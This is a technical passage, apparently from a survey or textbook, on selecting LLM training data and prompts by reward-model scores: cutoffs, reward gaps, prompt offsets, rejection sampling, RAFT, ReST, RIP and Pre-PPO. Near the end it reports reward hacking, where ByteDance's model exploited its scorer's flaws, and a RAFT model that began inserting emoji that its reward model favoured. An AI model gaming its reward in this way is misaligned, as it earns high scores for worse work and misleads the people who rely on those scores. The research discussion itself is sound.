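Written instructions can give an LLM judge a meaningful scale. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned ordinary web documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. Flow Judge, a judge model with 3.8 billion parameters, graded the pairs from 1, for an irrelevant answer, to 5, for one that addresses the query without vague or unnecessary content. Patel and colleagues kept pairs graded 4 or 5. This also removed answers with no basis in the source document and garbled instructions, which are faults on any topic.

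Even with a written scale, a judge may not apply it equally to every topic. At an earlier stage, when Patel and colleagues selected about 100,000 high-quality examples to train the model that writes the pairs, they balanced the examples by length, complexity and topic instead of relying on the judge to set the mix. They used keyword filters to find mathematics and code.

*WebSTAR* (2025) gives more evidence for its choice of cutoff. OpenAI's o4-mini graded every step in the paper's training data for agents that operate a computer. The researchers kept steps with a grade of at least 5, which the grading instructions define as the boundary for a partially correct step. They compared 100 grades with their own judgments and found that most disagreements came from o4-mini grading harmless exploratory steps too low. They also tried other cutoffs, training on 100,000 steps each time so that the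 effect of a stricter cutoff would not be confused with the effect of less data. They chose 5 to balance removing bad steps against keeping enough data.

Preference data can also give zero a meaning if annotators have a way to reject both responses. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a reward model trained on choices between two responses and an "outside option" with a fixed score of 0, which stands for accepting neither. With scores r₁ and r₂ and the type of random noise the experiment used, the probability of choosing neither is

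P(neither) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

For the bear stories' scores of 0.4 and −0.9, this gives about a 35 percent chance that an annotator rejects both. Adding 5 points to each score lowers it to 0.4 percent. The shift no longer cancels because the outside option stays at 0, so a rejection of both stories is evidence against the higher scores. The researchers tested the idea on simulated choices between movie reviews, where a positive score meant an acceptable response. It is less clear how well the method would work with human annotators and varied prompts.

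Annotators sometimes supply this information already. Wang and colleagues' annotators could mark a pair as "Neither response is valid," but the researchers left these answers out of the training data. That makes sense when the goal is to learn which response is better, but it also removes the judgments that could have set the level of the scores.

### Cutoffs on reward gaps

Each example in preference training data pairs a chosen response with a rejected one, so developers can filter by applying a cutoff to each response's score or to the gap between the two scores.

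*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, applies one cutoff to each response's score. An LLM judge grades the responses on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, then averages the grades into a score. The chosen response must reach the cutoff, 0.7 in the example configuration, and the rejected response must fall below it. If both reach it, the toolkit drops the pair for lack of contrast. It would therefore drop a pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.75 but keep a pair from another prompt with scores of 0.72 and 0.68, although the second pair's gap is only a fifth as large. If the judge scored the second prompt's responses 0.1 higher, the toolkit would drop that pair too.

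*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong et al., 2024) filters by the gap between two answers' scores on the same prompt. It pairs an answer from the initial language model with a version revised by a specially trained model, and keeps the pair only if the revised answer scores sufficiently higher. Any offset the prompt adds to both scores cancels, so a prompt that raises both gains no advantage. The minimum gap was 0.20 with the scorer PairRM and 0.02 with ArmoRM. A gap cutoff still has to be set for each scorer because their units differ.

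Gap cutoffs can still favor some prompts over others, because prompts differ in how widely their scores vary. For two randomly chosen responses to a prompt with normal scores and standard deviation s, the probability that their scores differ by more than g is

2 · [ 1 − Φ( g / (s√2) ) ].

With g = 1, this is about 48 percent for a prompt with a standard deviation of 1 and 16 percent for one with 0.5. Short factual questions, whose correct answers look alike, could lose most of their pairs this way. A gap also doesn't show whether the chosen response is good. A bad bear story paired with a much worse one can easily pass, whereas CuratorKIT's rule would reject the pair if the judge scored both below 0.7.

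### Moving a cutoff to new data

Developers may want to set a cutoff on one dataset and reuse it on another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with their six main reward models. They split the HelpSteer prompts into two halves, found the cutoff that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half, and applied it to the other half and to HelpSteer2. They then repeated the test with the halves swapped.

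The cutoffs kept 26 to 35 percent of the responses in the other half of HelpSteer. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six models. The table shows each model's average over the two runs and the mean human helpfulness rating of the responses above the cutoff.

| Reward model | Trained on | Share kept on HelpSteer2 | Mean rating of kept responses, HelpSteer | Mean rating of kept responses, HelpSteer2 |
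|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | preference pairs | 47% | 3.28 | 3.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | preference pairs | 32% | 3.24 | 3.39 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | preference pairs | 49% | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 55% | 3.35 | 3.29 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 59% | 3.28 | 3.36 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 56% | 3.32 | 3.20 |

A developer who expected to keep 30 percent of the new data would have kept nearly twice as much from some of these models. If scores are normally distributed and their spread doesn't change, the mean score must rise by about 0.75 standard deviations for the share kept to go from 30 to 59 percent.

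However, the ratings of the kept responses hardly changed. If HelpSteer2 simply contains more good responses, a cutoff on an absolute scale should keep a larger share of them, and keeping the same share from both datasets would be a mistake. Some evidence suggests that HelpSteer2 does contain more good responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept exactly 30 percent of HelpSteer2 by score, the selected responses had mean ratings of 3.35 to 3.54, higher than the same model's selection from HelpSteer in all six cases. But different people rated the two datasets under different procedures, so a 3 in one may not be equivalent to a 3 in the other.

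All six models scored the same HelpSteer2 responses, yet filtering kept 32 percent of them with one model and 59 percent with another. At least some of the models' scores must therefore have shifted between the datasets for reasons other than response quality.

The result also complicates Wang and colleagues' advice. The three models trained on ratings changed most in the share of data they kept, and the most stable model was trained on preference pairs. Six models are too few to establish that rating-trained models transfer worse, and their larger shares might reflect more accurate scoring of absolute quality. Still, training on a scale with defined points evidently does not let a developer predict how much of a new dataset will pass the cutoff.

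Bad responses were somewhat more common above the cutoff on HelpSteer2 than on HelpSteer. Between 0.4 and 3.1 percent of the kept responses had a rating below 2 on HelpSteer, compared with 3.4 to 8.5 percent on HelpSteer2. The increases were largest for Tulu 3 and DPA-Mistral. Checking a sample of the new data by hand before reusing a cutoff would reveal both the changed share and the extra bad responses.

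### When a low score is right

A cutoff can reject a prompt altogether, which is a clear advantage over keeping the best response to every prompt. Some prompts have no good answer, for instance because they ask about a missing attachment. Others are too hard for the model that wrote the responses, like the 54 IFEval prompts on which all six responses failed the automatic check. Training on the best of six failed responses would do little good. Many datasets also have only one response per prompt, so any filter has to compare across prompts unless the developer generates more responses.

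The human ratings suggest that these comparisons are useful. On HelpSteer, keeping the top 30 percent by score gave a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 across the six reward models. Random selection would have given 2.83, and selection by the ratings themselves 3.73. The reward models therefore achieved roughly 40 to 55 percent of the possible improvement over random selection, even though their scores may contain arbitrary offsets.

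But an example with a high reward score can still have faults. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted known errors in synthetic training data and compared a reward filter with one that looked for claims the source documents did not support. The two filters rejected largely different examples. The quality of the fine-tuned models depended mainly on the size of the model that generated the data, and less on filtering.

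Whether to use one cutoff or a separate one for each topic depends on why the topics' scores differ. In the example with means of 1.0 and −0.5, a single cutoff of 1 keeps 28 percent of the data overall. Keeping 28 percent of each topic instead requires cutoffs of about 1.57 and 0.07. If the difference between the topics is entirely prompt offset, the two cutoffs correspond to the same quality. If it is entirely a difference in quality, the developer will accept answers on the second topic that are up to 1.5 points worse than answers rejected on the first, which may be acceptable if it keeps the topic in the training data.

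## Choosing sampled responses per prompt or from the whole pool

A filter can only keep or discard examples already in a dataset. A developer who can run a language model can also sample several responses to each prompt and train on the best ones. This is called rejection sampling, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in its area. The name comes from statistics, where people draw samples from an easy distribution and reject some of them so that the rest imitate a distribution that is harder to sample from.

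The developer chooses prompts, often reusing those from an earlier round of fine-tuning, and has the current language model write several responses to each. A reward model scores every response. The developer then selects responses by score and fine-tunes the language model on them as if people had written them. According to Lambert, Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 chat models used this method.

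Best-of-N sampling is rejection sampling without the fine-tuning step. It returns the highest-scoring response to the user and leaves the language model unchanged. It has to choose one response for every prompt, so it never compares scores across prompts. Rejection sampling only has to produce a good training set, so the developer can take several responses to one prompt and none to another.

### Two rules, one grid of scores

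With M prompts and N responses to each, the scores form a grid r(i, j), where i is the prompt and j the response. Lambert defines two ways to select from it:

- best per prompt: for each prompt i, keep the response j with the largest r(i, j);
- best K overall: put all M × N scores in one list and keep the K largest.

The second rule, pooled selection, works like a quantile cutoff, so the share of a prompt's responses that it keeps depends on the prompt's mean score. Lambert illustrates both rules with five prompts and four responses to each. The last column adds the prompt means.

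| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.450 |

Selecting the best response per prompt keeps the scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.76. Selecting the best five responses overall keeps 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which average 0.78 but include two responses to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5. Selecting overall can never give a lower average, because it keeps the five highest scores in the grid. Its higher average is therefore no evidence that it is the better rule.

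Adding 0.3 to every score for prompt 5 changes the scores to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 but changes none of the reward model's preferences. The table shows how many responses to each prompt the rules keep before this change, after it, and after centering, which subtracts each prompt's mean score from its scores.

| Prompt | Best per prompt | Best five overall | Best five overall, prompt 5 raised by 0.3 | Best five overall, centered scores |
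|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The offset adds two responses to prompt 5 to the selection and removes prompt 1, although nothing about prompt 1 has changed. Each prompt's four responses are ranked the same way in every column. If a larger offset raised prompt 5's scores by 1, best overall would keep all four of its responses, including the one that originally scored 0.3.

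Centering gives the same result with or without the offset. Here it happens to keep one response per prompt, but only narrowly, since the best response to prompt 5 is 0.15 above its prompt's mean and the second-best response to prompt 3 is 0.125 above its own. If the best response to prompt 5 had scored 0.55 instead of 0.6, the second-best response to prompt 3 would have replaced it. Centering still favors prompts whose responses vary widely in score, and it removes any real differences in quality that the prompt means reflect, a loss that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski have measured.

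### What each rule gives up

Choosing the best response for each prompt is unaffected by the prompt offset, but it keeps the least bad response when all of them are bad. On IFEval, all six responses failed on 54 of the 541 prompts, so 10 percent of a training set chosen this way would be failed responses even with a perfect reward model. Choosing the best responses overall can leave out such prompts, but it can also leave out prompts with good responses because the reward model scores responses to that kind of prompt low.

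Which rule selects better responses depends on how much of the variation between prompts is real quality. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a total variance of 1 and a between-prompt share of p. A developer samples four responses to each prompt and keeps a quarter of them all. On average, the best of four draws from a normal distribution is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the top quarter of the whole distribution is 1.27 above. Let q be the fraction of the variance between prompts that reflects quality, with the rest coming from unrelated offsets, and treat all variation within prompts as quality. The average quality of the selected responses, relative to the whole pool, is then

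best per prompt: 1.03 · √(1 − p)
best overall: 1.27 · [ (1 − p) + q · p ].

With p = 0.55, the middle of the range for scorers on HelpSteer, this gives 0.69 for best per prompt and 0.57 + 0.70q for best overall. Best overall therefore gives 0.57 if the prompt means are all offset (q = 0) and 1.27 if they are all quality (q = 1), and the two methods are equal when q is about 0.17. Some of the variation within prompts is surely also error, which lowers the break-even point.

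That standard isn't high. Best overall could meet it on HelpSteer, but perhaps not on HelpSteer2, where the human ratings show no detectable differences between prompts.

How much the language model can learn also matters, not only average quality. Best-overall selection raises average quality partly by choosing prompts that the model already answers well, which leave it less to learn.

### How RAFT and ReST compare responses

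Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) have used both rules in *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning). The first version of their paper used pooled selection, generating one response to each prompt in a batch and keeping a fixed fraction of the batch with the highest rewards. Its language experiments aimed for positive movie reviews and less toxic text. The rewards came from classifiers that judge single texts, so the scores have no free constant for each prompt.

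The later version added experiments with a reward model trained on preference pairs and switched to keeping the best of K responses to each prompt. It says that the prompt strongly affects such a reward and that "the comparison across different prompts is meaningless." The paper still recommends ranking across prompts where rewards are comparable, because this uses the samples more efficiently. The training loss doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable across prompts, but "meaningless" is too strong for trained reward models.

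Dong and colleagues also tested the method with corrupted rewards. In one test, each prompt had a 20 percent chance of receiving noise centered on a value between −0.75 and 1 that was the same for all its responses. RAFT, with 32 responses per prompt, still performed well, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward. RAFT was certain to tolerate the common shift, which could not change which response it selected. It also tolerated the random noise around that shift, which could have changed the selection.

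Choosing the best response per prompt does not protect against a reward model that ranks responses to the same prompt badly. In an early experiment, Dong and colleagues' reward model favored responses with emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon began to put them in random places. The researchers noticed that the selected data had become less diverse, and they cleaned or deleted the affected examples.

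Standard software now also offers best-per-prompt selection as a setting. An example in Nvidia's documentation for rejection sampling generates eight responses to each prompt and keeps one.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, used a single cutoff for all prompts and raised it in steps. Each prompt was a sentence to translate. In a Grow step, the language model wrote many translations of every sentence, for example 100 for each German sentence in one dataset. In each Improve step that followed, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the translations that scored above the cutoff. The cutoffs were 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and shorter runs skipped some of the lower ones.

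The ReST paper describes its scorer as a reward model trained on human preferences, but the scorer was MetricX, which learns to predict people's quality ratings of translations and is not a Bradley-Terry model. ReST is therefore not a precedent for applying one cutoff to scores from a reward model trained on preference pairs.

On German-to-English translation, ReST raised the average score from 70.9 out of 100 for ordinary supervised training to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after a second Grow step with three more Improve steps. Human raters also preferred ReST's translations to the supervised model's, but their ranking of the ReST variants differed from the ranking by MetricX score, and they rated one Grow step best.

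Gulcehre and colleagues recognized that a single cutoff could leave harder sentences with no training data, so they also tried a separate cutoff for each sentence. In one version it was a percentile of that sentence's scores. In another it lay between the sentence's mean and maximum score:

cutoff = γ · maximum + (1 − γ) · mean.

Prompt 3 in Lambert's grid has a maximum score of 0.9 and a mean of 0.575, so setting γ to 0.5 gives a cutoff of about 0.74. Adding the same offset to all of this prompt's scores shifts the maximum, the mean and the cutoff equally, so the same responses pass the cutoff.

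Both versions gave results similar to the single cutoff. The experiment directly compared selecting within prompts and across them, but its conditions made similar results more likely. All of the prompts belonged to one task, the scorer was trained on ratings, and the researchers judged the results by MetricX's own scores. The results could be quite different for a mixture of stories, code and career advice scored by a model trained on preference pairs.

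Lambert provides code for another comparison, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The code fine-tunes a model on either the best response per prompt or the best K responses overall, and compares each with a random selection of the same kind. It measures the share of final answers that are exactly right. The textbook explains how to interpret the comparisons but reports no results.

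Even with results, these controls would not fully separate the effect of selecting better responses from the effect of selecting more useful prompts. If the best K responses overall beat K random ones, either effect or both could be the reason. A further control could keep the same number of responses to each prompt as the best-K rule but choose them at random. Any remaining advantage of the best-K rule would have to come from the choice of responses.

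### Rewards that mean the same on every prompt

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a solution's final result with the known one. The reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A 1 means the same on every prompt, so *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* has no prompt offset to remove. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a simplified version of ReST for mathematics and code that filters responses with this kind of reward, so it needs no schedule of rising cutoffs.

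*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested RAFT with verifiable rewards. They sampled four solutions to each mathematics problem and trained only on the correct ones. Keeping the best responses per prompt, if applied literally, would keep all four solutions when all are wrong, because they tie for the highest reward. RAFT can discard them here because "wrong" means the same thing on every problem.

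The table gives a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. RAFT++ adds to RAFT a correction for training on responses from a slightly older version of the model, and limits on how strongly any one response can affect training. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning method that also learns from incorrect solutions.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
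| None (starting model) | 23.6% |
| RAFT | 52.3% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% |
| GRPO | 56.3% |

GRPO subtracts the prompt's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. To find out which part of this matters, Xiong and colleagues started from Reinforce, a simpler method that uses the rewards directly, and changed one thing at a time. Subtracting the mean did not raise the reward, and dividing by the standard deviation added little. Leaving out the prompts whose solutions were all wrong gave the largest improvement, and the researchers conclude that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from ignoring these prompts.

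One of these results fits that explanation poorly. Subtracting the mean reward did not help on its own, even though it should also have removed the influence of the all-wrong prompts, because four equal rewards all become zero. The experiment still shows that dropping such prompts can be valuable, and choosing the best response per prompt cannot drop them with an ordinary reward model.

Training data selected with verifiable rewards still favors easy problems, because the model actually solves them more often. If it solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, four attempts at each will yield an average of 3.6 correct solutions to the first and 0.4 to the second. The harder problem has a 34 percent chance of appearing in the training data, which rises to 81 percent with 16 attempts. A developer can correct for the imbalance by sampling more solutions to hard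 problems or limiting the number kept for each problem.

### Best per prompt, then a cutoff

A developer can combine the two rules by taking the best response to each prompt and then discarding any that score below a cutoff. In Lambert's grid, a cutoff of 0.65 removes the best response to prompt 5, which scored 0.6, and keeps the other four. If prompt 5's scores all rise by 0.3, its best response is kept too, and the other four stay. The offset can still affect whether a prompt appears in the training data, but it cannot add more than one response to that prompt or change which response is selected.

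The right cutoff depends on the reward model. Dong and colleagues trained two reward models on the same preference data and subtracted a constant from each one's scores so that their starting language model would score about 0. The constants were 4.82 and 14.4, so before that adjustment, a cutoff of 10 would have been above the starting model's score on one reward model and below it on the other.

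The cutoff also has to depend on the number of samples per prompt. The best of 4 responses scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the prompt's mean, and the best of 32 scores 2.07 above. A developer who samples more responses without raising the cutoff will accept more prompts, even though the typical response is no better.

A cutoff on the winner's lead over its prompt's mean score would not depend on the offset. The leads in the grid are 0.275, 0.225, 0.325, 0.275 and 0.15, so a minimum of 0.2 drops prompt 5 whatever its offset. But a small lead only means that the responses scored alike, so the cutoff could drop a prompt whether its four responses were all excellent or all terrible.

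Where an automatic check exists, it can identify which prompts have an acceptable response, and the reward model can select among the responses that pass. Stories and career advice have no such check, so people or an LLM judge with written criteria would have to identify which prompts have an acceptable response.

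## Selecting and ordering training prompts by reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own responses as it trains, so the developer chooses only the prompts and their order. Some developers base that choice on reward scores. They have a model answer each prompt, score the answers, and keep or drop the prompt based on the scores. But they disagree about whether a low score means that the prompt is bad and should be dropped, or that it is hard and may be among the most useful to train on.

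The two responses to the career question score 3.1 and 2.4, and the two responses to the bear story score 0.4 and −0.9. A developer who drops prompts with low-scoring responses keeps the career question, and one who looks for hard prompts keeps the bear story. If a prompt offset raises the bear story's scores by 5, each developer makes the opposite choice.

### Low scores as a sign of a bad prompt

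Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, read a low score as a sign of a bad prompt. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), assumes that unclear or contradictory prompts make a language model guess, so that its responses are poor and vary widely. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model identifies the best and the worst. RIP keeps the prompt if it passes three tests:

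- the worst response's reward is above a minimum;
- the worst response's length is above a minimum;
- the reward gap between the best and the worst response is below a maximum.

A prompt offset affects only the first test. It cancels in the gap, and it doesn't change which response ranks worst, so that response's length stays the same.

Yu and colleagues tested RIP on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT that includes many nonsensical or incomplete prompts. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and ArmoRM scored them. They then trained the same Llama model on the best and worst responses with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. They tried cutoffs at several percentiles, and their best model used the median for all of RIP's three tests. The table shows its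 results on three benchmarks judged by language models. The AlpacaEval 2 figure is a win rate adjusted for answer length.

| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| All | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Passed the reward and length tests | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Passed all three tests | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

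Training on less than a quarter of the prompts gave clearly better results than training on all of them. Filters that used a much larger Llama model to judge only the prompt text did slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2 than no filter, so the responses seem to contain information that is hard to get from the prompt. The benefit doesn't come only from avoiding very bad rejected responses. Keeping all the prompts but replacing each worst response with one at the 25th percentile gave an AlpacaEval 2 result of 48.2.

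To compare the measures, Yu and colleagues also filtered by each one separately. They evaluated each resulting model by its mean ArmoRM score on about 470 held-out prompts. The table gives the best result for each measure.

| Measure used to filter | Prompts kept | Mean score on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 0.1831 |
| Worst response's reward | highest 40% | 0.1880 |
| Worst response's length | highest 40% | 0.1859 |
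| Reward gap | smallest 50% | 0.1854 |
| Average reward | highest 50% | 0.1849 |
| Best response's reward | highest 75% | 0.1841 |
| All three RIP tests | see above | 0.1898 |

The most effective single measure is the worst response's reward, which the prompt's offset can change. The offset cannot explain why this measure works so much better than the best response's reward, because it raises the worst, average and best rewards by the same amount. A likelier reason is that the worst reward equals the best reward minus the gap between them, so selecting for a high worst reward also favors prompts with small gaps. Every model answered the same held-out prompts, so offsets cancel in this comparison too, although the same reward model selected the training prompts and scored the answers.

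Evidence from outside the reward model also suggests that worst-response rewards carry information about prompts. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the WildChat prompts without seeing any responses, and it rated 32 percent of them low quality. That share fell to 8 percent after filtering by the worst response's reward, 14 percent after filtering by its length, and 27 percent after filtering by the gap. Applying all three filters reduced it to zero.

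Along with garbled text, the filter removed clear prompts that call for a refusal. GPT-4 declined to answer about 12 percent of the original prompts on safety grounds in at least one of three attempts, and almost none of these prompts passed the filter. Refusals are typically short and score low, so RIP drops the prompts that call for them. A model trained on the remaining prompts gets hardly any practice at refusing.

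The two measures without an offset can also change the mix of prompts. A question with a one-line answer is unlikely to pass a test for long responses. Yu and colleagues found that prompts with large gaps were often about coding, software and other technical subjects, and were not necessarily bad.

RIP also worked with human ratings, but the version that worked best on them used only the length test. On HelpSteer2, this version raised the AlpacaEval 2 result from 25.2 to 34.6. Filtering only by the rejected response's rating raised the held-out score from 0.1458 to 0.1480, while filtering only by length raised it to 0.1513. The smaller gain from ratings fits Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 hardly differ between prompts, although the rating used for filtering combined helpfulness with four other qualities, such as complexity.

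The same ArmoRM cutoffs kept very different shares of the data when the researchers applied them to other prompts and models. The reward and length tests kept 34 percent of the WildChat prompts but 81 percent of a set that the Llama model had written itself, using random WildChat prompts as examples. With a 70-billion-parameter model, all three tests together kept 44 percent of the WildChat prompts instead of 23 percent. Part of that increase may come from sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 64. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of 64 responses is on average 2.34 standard deviations below the prompt's mean, and the worst of 32 is only 2.07 below. Filtering still raised AlpacaEval 2 scores, from 49.1 to 58.3 with the self-written prompts and from 54.3 to 67.7 with the larger model.

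### How one cutoff changes the topics

Several of the same researchers applied RIP to synthetic prompts in *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025). They had a language model study two example prompts, then plan and write a similar one. The researchers noticed that using a single cutoff for all the new prompts shifted the distribution of topics, because each topic had its own distribution of scores.

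They therefore replaced the cutoff with a comparison within small groups. They sorted their example prompts into eight categories, such as storytelling, programming and business. They then formed 5,000 pairs of examples, each from a single category, and had the model write 32 new prompts from each pair. A new prompt's score was the lowest reward among its sampled responses, as in RIP. The researchers kept the highest-scoring prompt from each group of 32, which left 5,000 prompts.

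Every group contributes exactly one prompt, so a category with low scores stays in the training data. An offset shared by all the prompts in a group also cancels, much as it does between responses to the same prompt. But each of the 32 prompts also has its own offset. For example, one storytelling prompt may ask for a short poem and another for a long story, and a reward model with a length bias will favor one of them.

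How much this matters depends on how much the offsets vary within a group. Suppose quality and offset are independent and normally distributed. If they vary equally, the offset accounts for half of the winner's expected lead over the group average. If the offsets' standard deviation is half that of quality, the offset accounts for a fifth. Grouping by category and examples should make the offsets more alike, but it also makes the prompts more alike in quality.

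The method can't undo an earlier topic shift either. The example prompts were about 4,000 WildChat prompts that had already passed RIP's original cutoffs, so any topics those cutoffs had made less common were underrepresented in the examples. The method also keeps the best prompt from each group of 32, even if all of them are bad.

With DPO, selection within groups raised the average score on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard from 53.9 to 54.7. RIP brought a larger gain on human-written WildChat prompts in the same study, from 46.8 to 50.7, which Yu and colleagues attribute to human prompts being noisier. The comparison is between filtered and unfiltered prompts, so we can't tell from it whether selection within groups trains a better model than a single cutoff would.

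A similar bias appeared when developers looked for hard prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained language models to play characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the reward model on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and its prompt included the character's instructions and the whole conversation so far. When the developers selected the prompts with the lowest average reward, roleplay and romantic conversations were overrepresented by a factor of four. These conversations tend to be long, and long conversations scored lower. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's reward models also gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts.

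Nie and colleagues replaced average reward with the variance of each prompt's rewards, which stays the same if a constant is added to all of them. The long conversations may also have been harder, but a developer who wanted hard prompts of every kind would have ended up mostly with long conversations.

### Low scores as a sign of a useful prompt

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) added five million new prompts to an existing set of one million, but the trained model did no better than before. They then chose low-scoring prompts.

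To find out why, they looked at the scores on the new prompts. Their scorer compares a response with a reference answer and returns a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known solution. For other tasks, it is the best of several responses from an earlier version of the language model, as chosen by a Bradley-Terry reward model. About 90 percent of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which should have meant that the model's responses were better than the references. But when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse. The model was exploiting flaws in the scorer, which is known as reward hacking, and the hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

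Shen and colleagues' selection method, Pre-PPO, keeps the 10 percent of new prompts with the lowest scores and adds them to the original million prompts. They argue that these prompts are harder for the model and less prone to reward hacking.

This scorer doesn't add an arbitrary offset for each prompt, because 0.5 has a fixed meaning. Scores still differed between domains, and the references may be one reason. A response to a mathematics problem can at best match a correct solution, whereas a story can be better than the reference story or exploit the scorer's flaws to be rated above it. Shen and colleagues therefore normalized the scores within each domain before selecting prompts.

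Suppose half the prompts are mathematics, with an average score of 0.5, and half are creative writing, with an average of 0.8, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest 10 percent overall would contain about a fifth of the mathematics prompts and almost no creative writing. After normalizing scores within each category, the lowest 10 percent would contain 10 percent of each. But if the model is weaker at mathematics, normalization removes that information too.

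Shen and colleagues combined Pre-PPO with training on code and mathematics first. The table gives overall scores on the harder of their two internal test sets, for models with about 25 and 150 billion parameters.

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts only | 23.9 | 34.0 |
| Pre-PPO alone | not reported | 35.1 |
| Pre-PPO, with code and mathematics first | 25.1 | 35.4 |

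Most of the larger model's gain therefore came from prompt selection, even though the researchers had selected the prompts with the smaller model. Human evaluators also scored the combined method higher overall, at 67.6 compared with 64.4. In a separate test with the smaller model, Pre-PPO matched ordinary training for the first 2,000 steps and then kept improving until step 4,000, while ordinary training leveled off.

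Keeping the lowest 20 or 50 percent of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10 percent. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. But in their ablations they did not test a random 10 percent of the new prompts, so part of the benefit could come from adding a modest number of new prompts, whatever their scores. They also did not test selection without normalization.

The rule worked less well for mathematics than for creative writing. Performance improved slightly when the researchers put back the mathematics and logic prompts that Pre-PPO had removed. High scores on creative tasks often came from reward hacking, while high scores on problems with known answers were more likely to mean that the model had solved them. Normalizing by domain gives both kinds of score the same average but doesn't remove this difference.

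### How both rules can work

GPT-4 judged nearly a third of the WildChat prompts to be low quality, so a low score there often indicated a bad prompt. ByteDance's main problem was instead high scores, which often came from reward hacking.

The scores also measured different things. ArmoRM scores each response on its own, and responses to a garbled prompt score low. For ByteDance's open-ended tasks, the score was relative to a reference response. The reference for a garbled prompt is probably poor too, because it answered the same prompt, so the prompt would tend to score near 0.5 and not among the lowest. A mathematics problem with an incorrect reference solution could still score very low.

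Yu and colleagues tested the opposite of their rule on HelpSteer2 by keeping the quarter of prompts with the lowest-rated rejected responses. The held-out score was 0.1442, slightly below the 0.1458 for all the prompts. This is weak evidence against preferring low scores in general, since the smaller dataset could explain the difference.

A developer can tell which reading applies by checking a sample of low-scoring prompts and their responses from each topic. If most of the prompts are incoherent, dropping them makes sense. If the prompts are clear but the responses are wrong, the prompts are worth keeping. If both are good, the topic's low scores are probably misleading.

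### Measures without the offset

Developers can also rank prompts by differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The table compares several measures on the career question and the bear story. The last row uses a formula explained below.

| Measure | Career question | Bear story | Bear story, all scores raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst response's reward | 2.4 | −0.9 | 4.1 |
| Average reward | 2.75 | −0.25 | 4.75 |
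| Best minus worst | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Best minus average | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Variance of the rewards | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Exploration Potential Score, β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

A simple version compares the developer's own model with a stronger one. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4 and their own model answer each prompt. They kept the prompt only if

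r(x, GPT-4's response) − r(x, own model's response) > ε,

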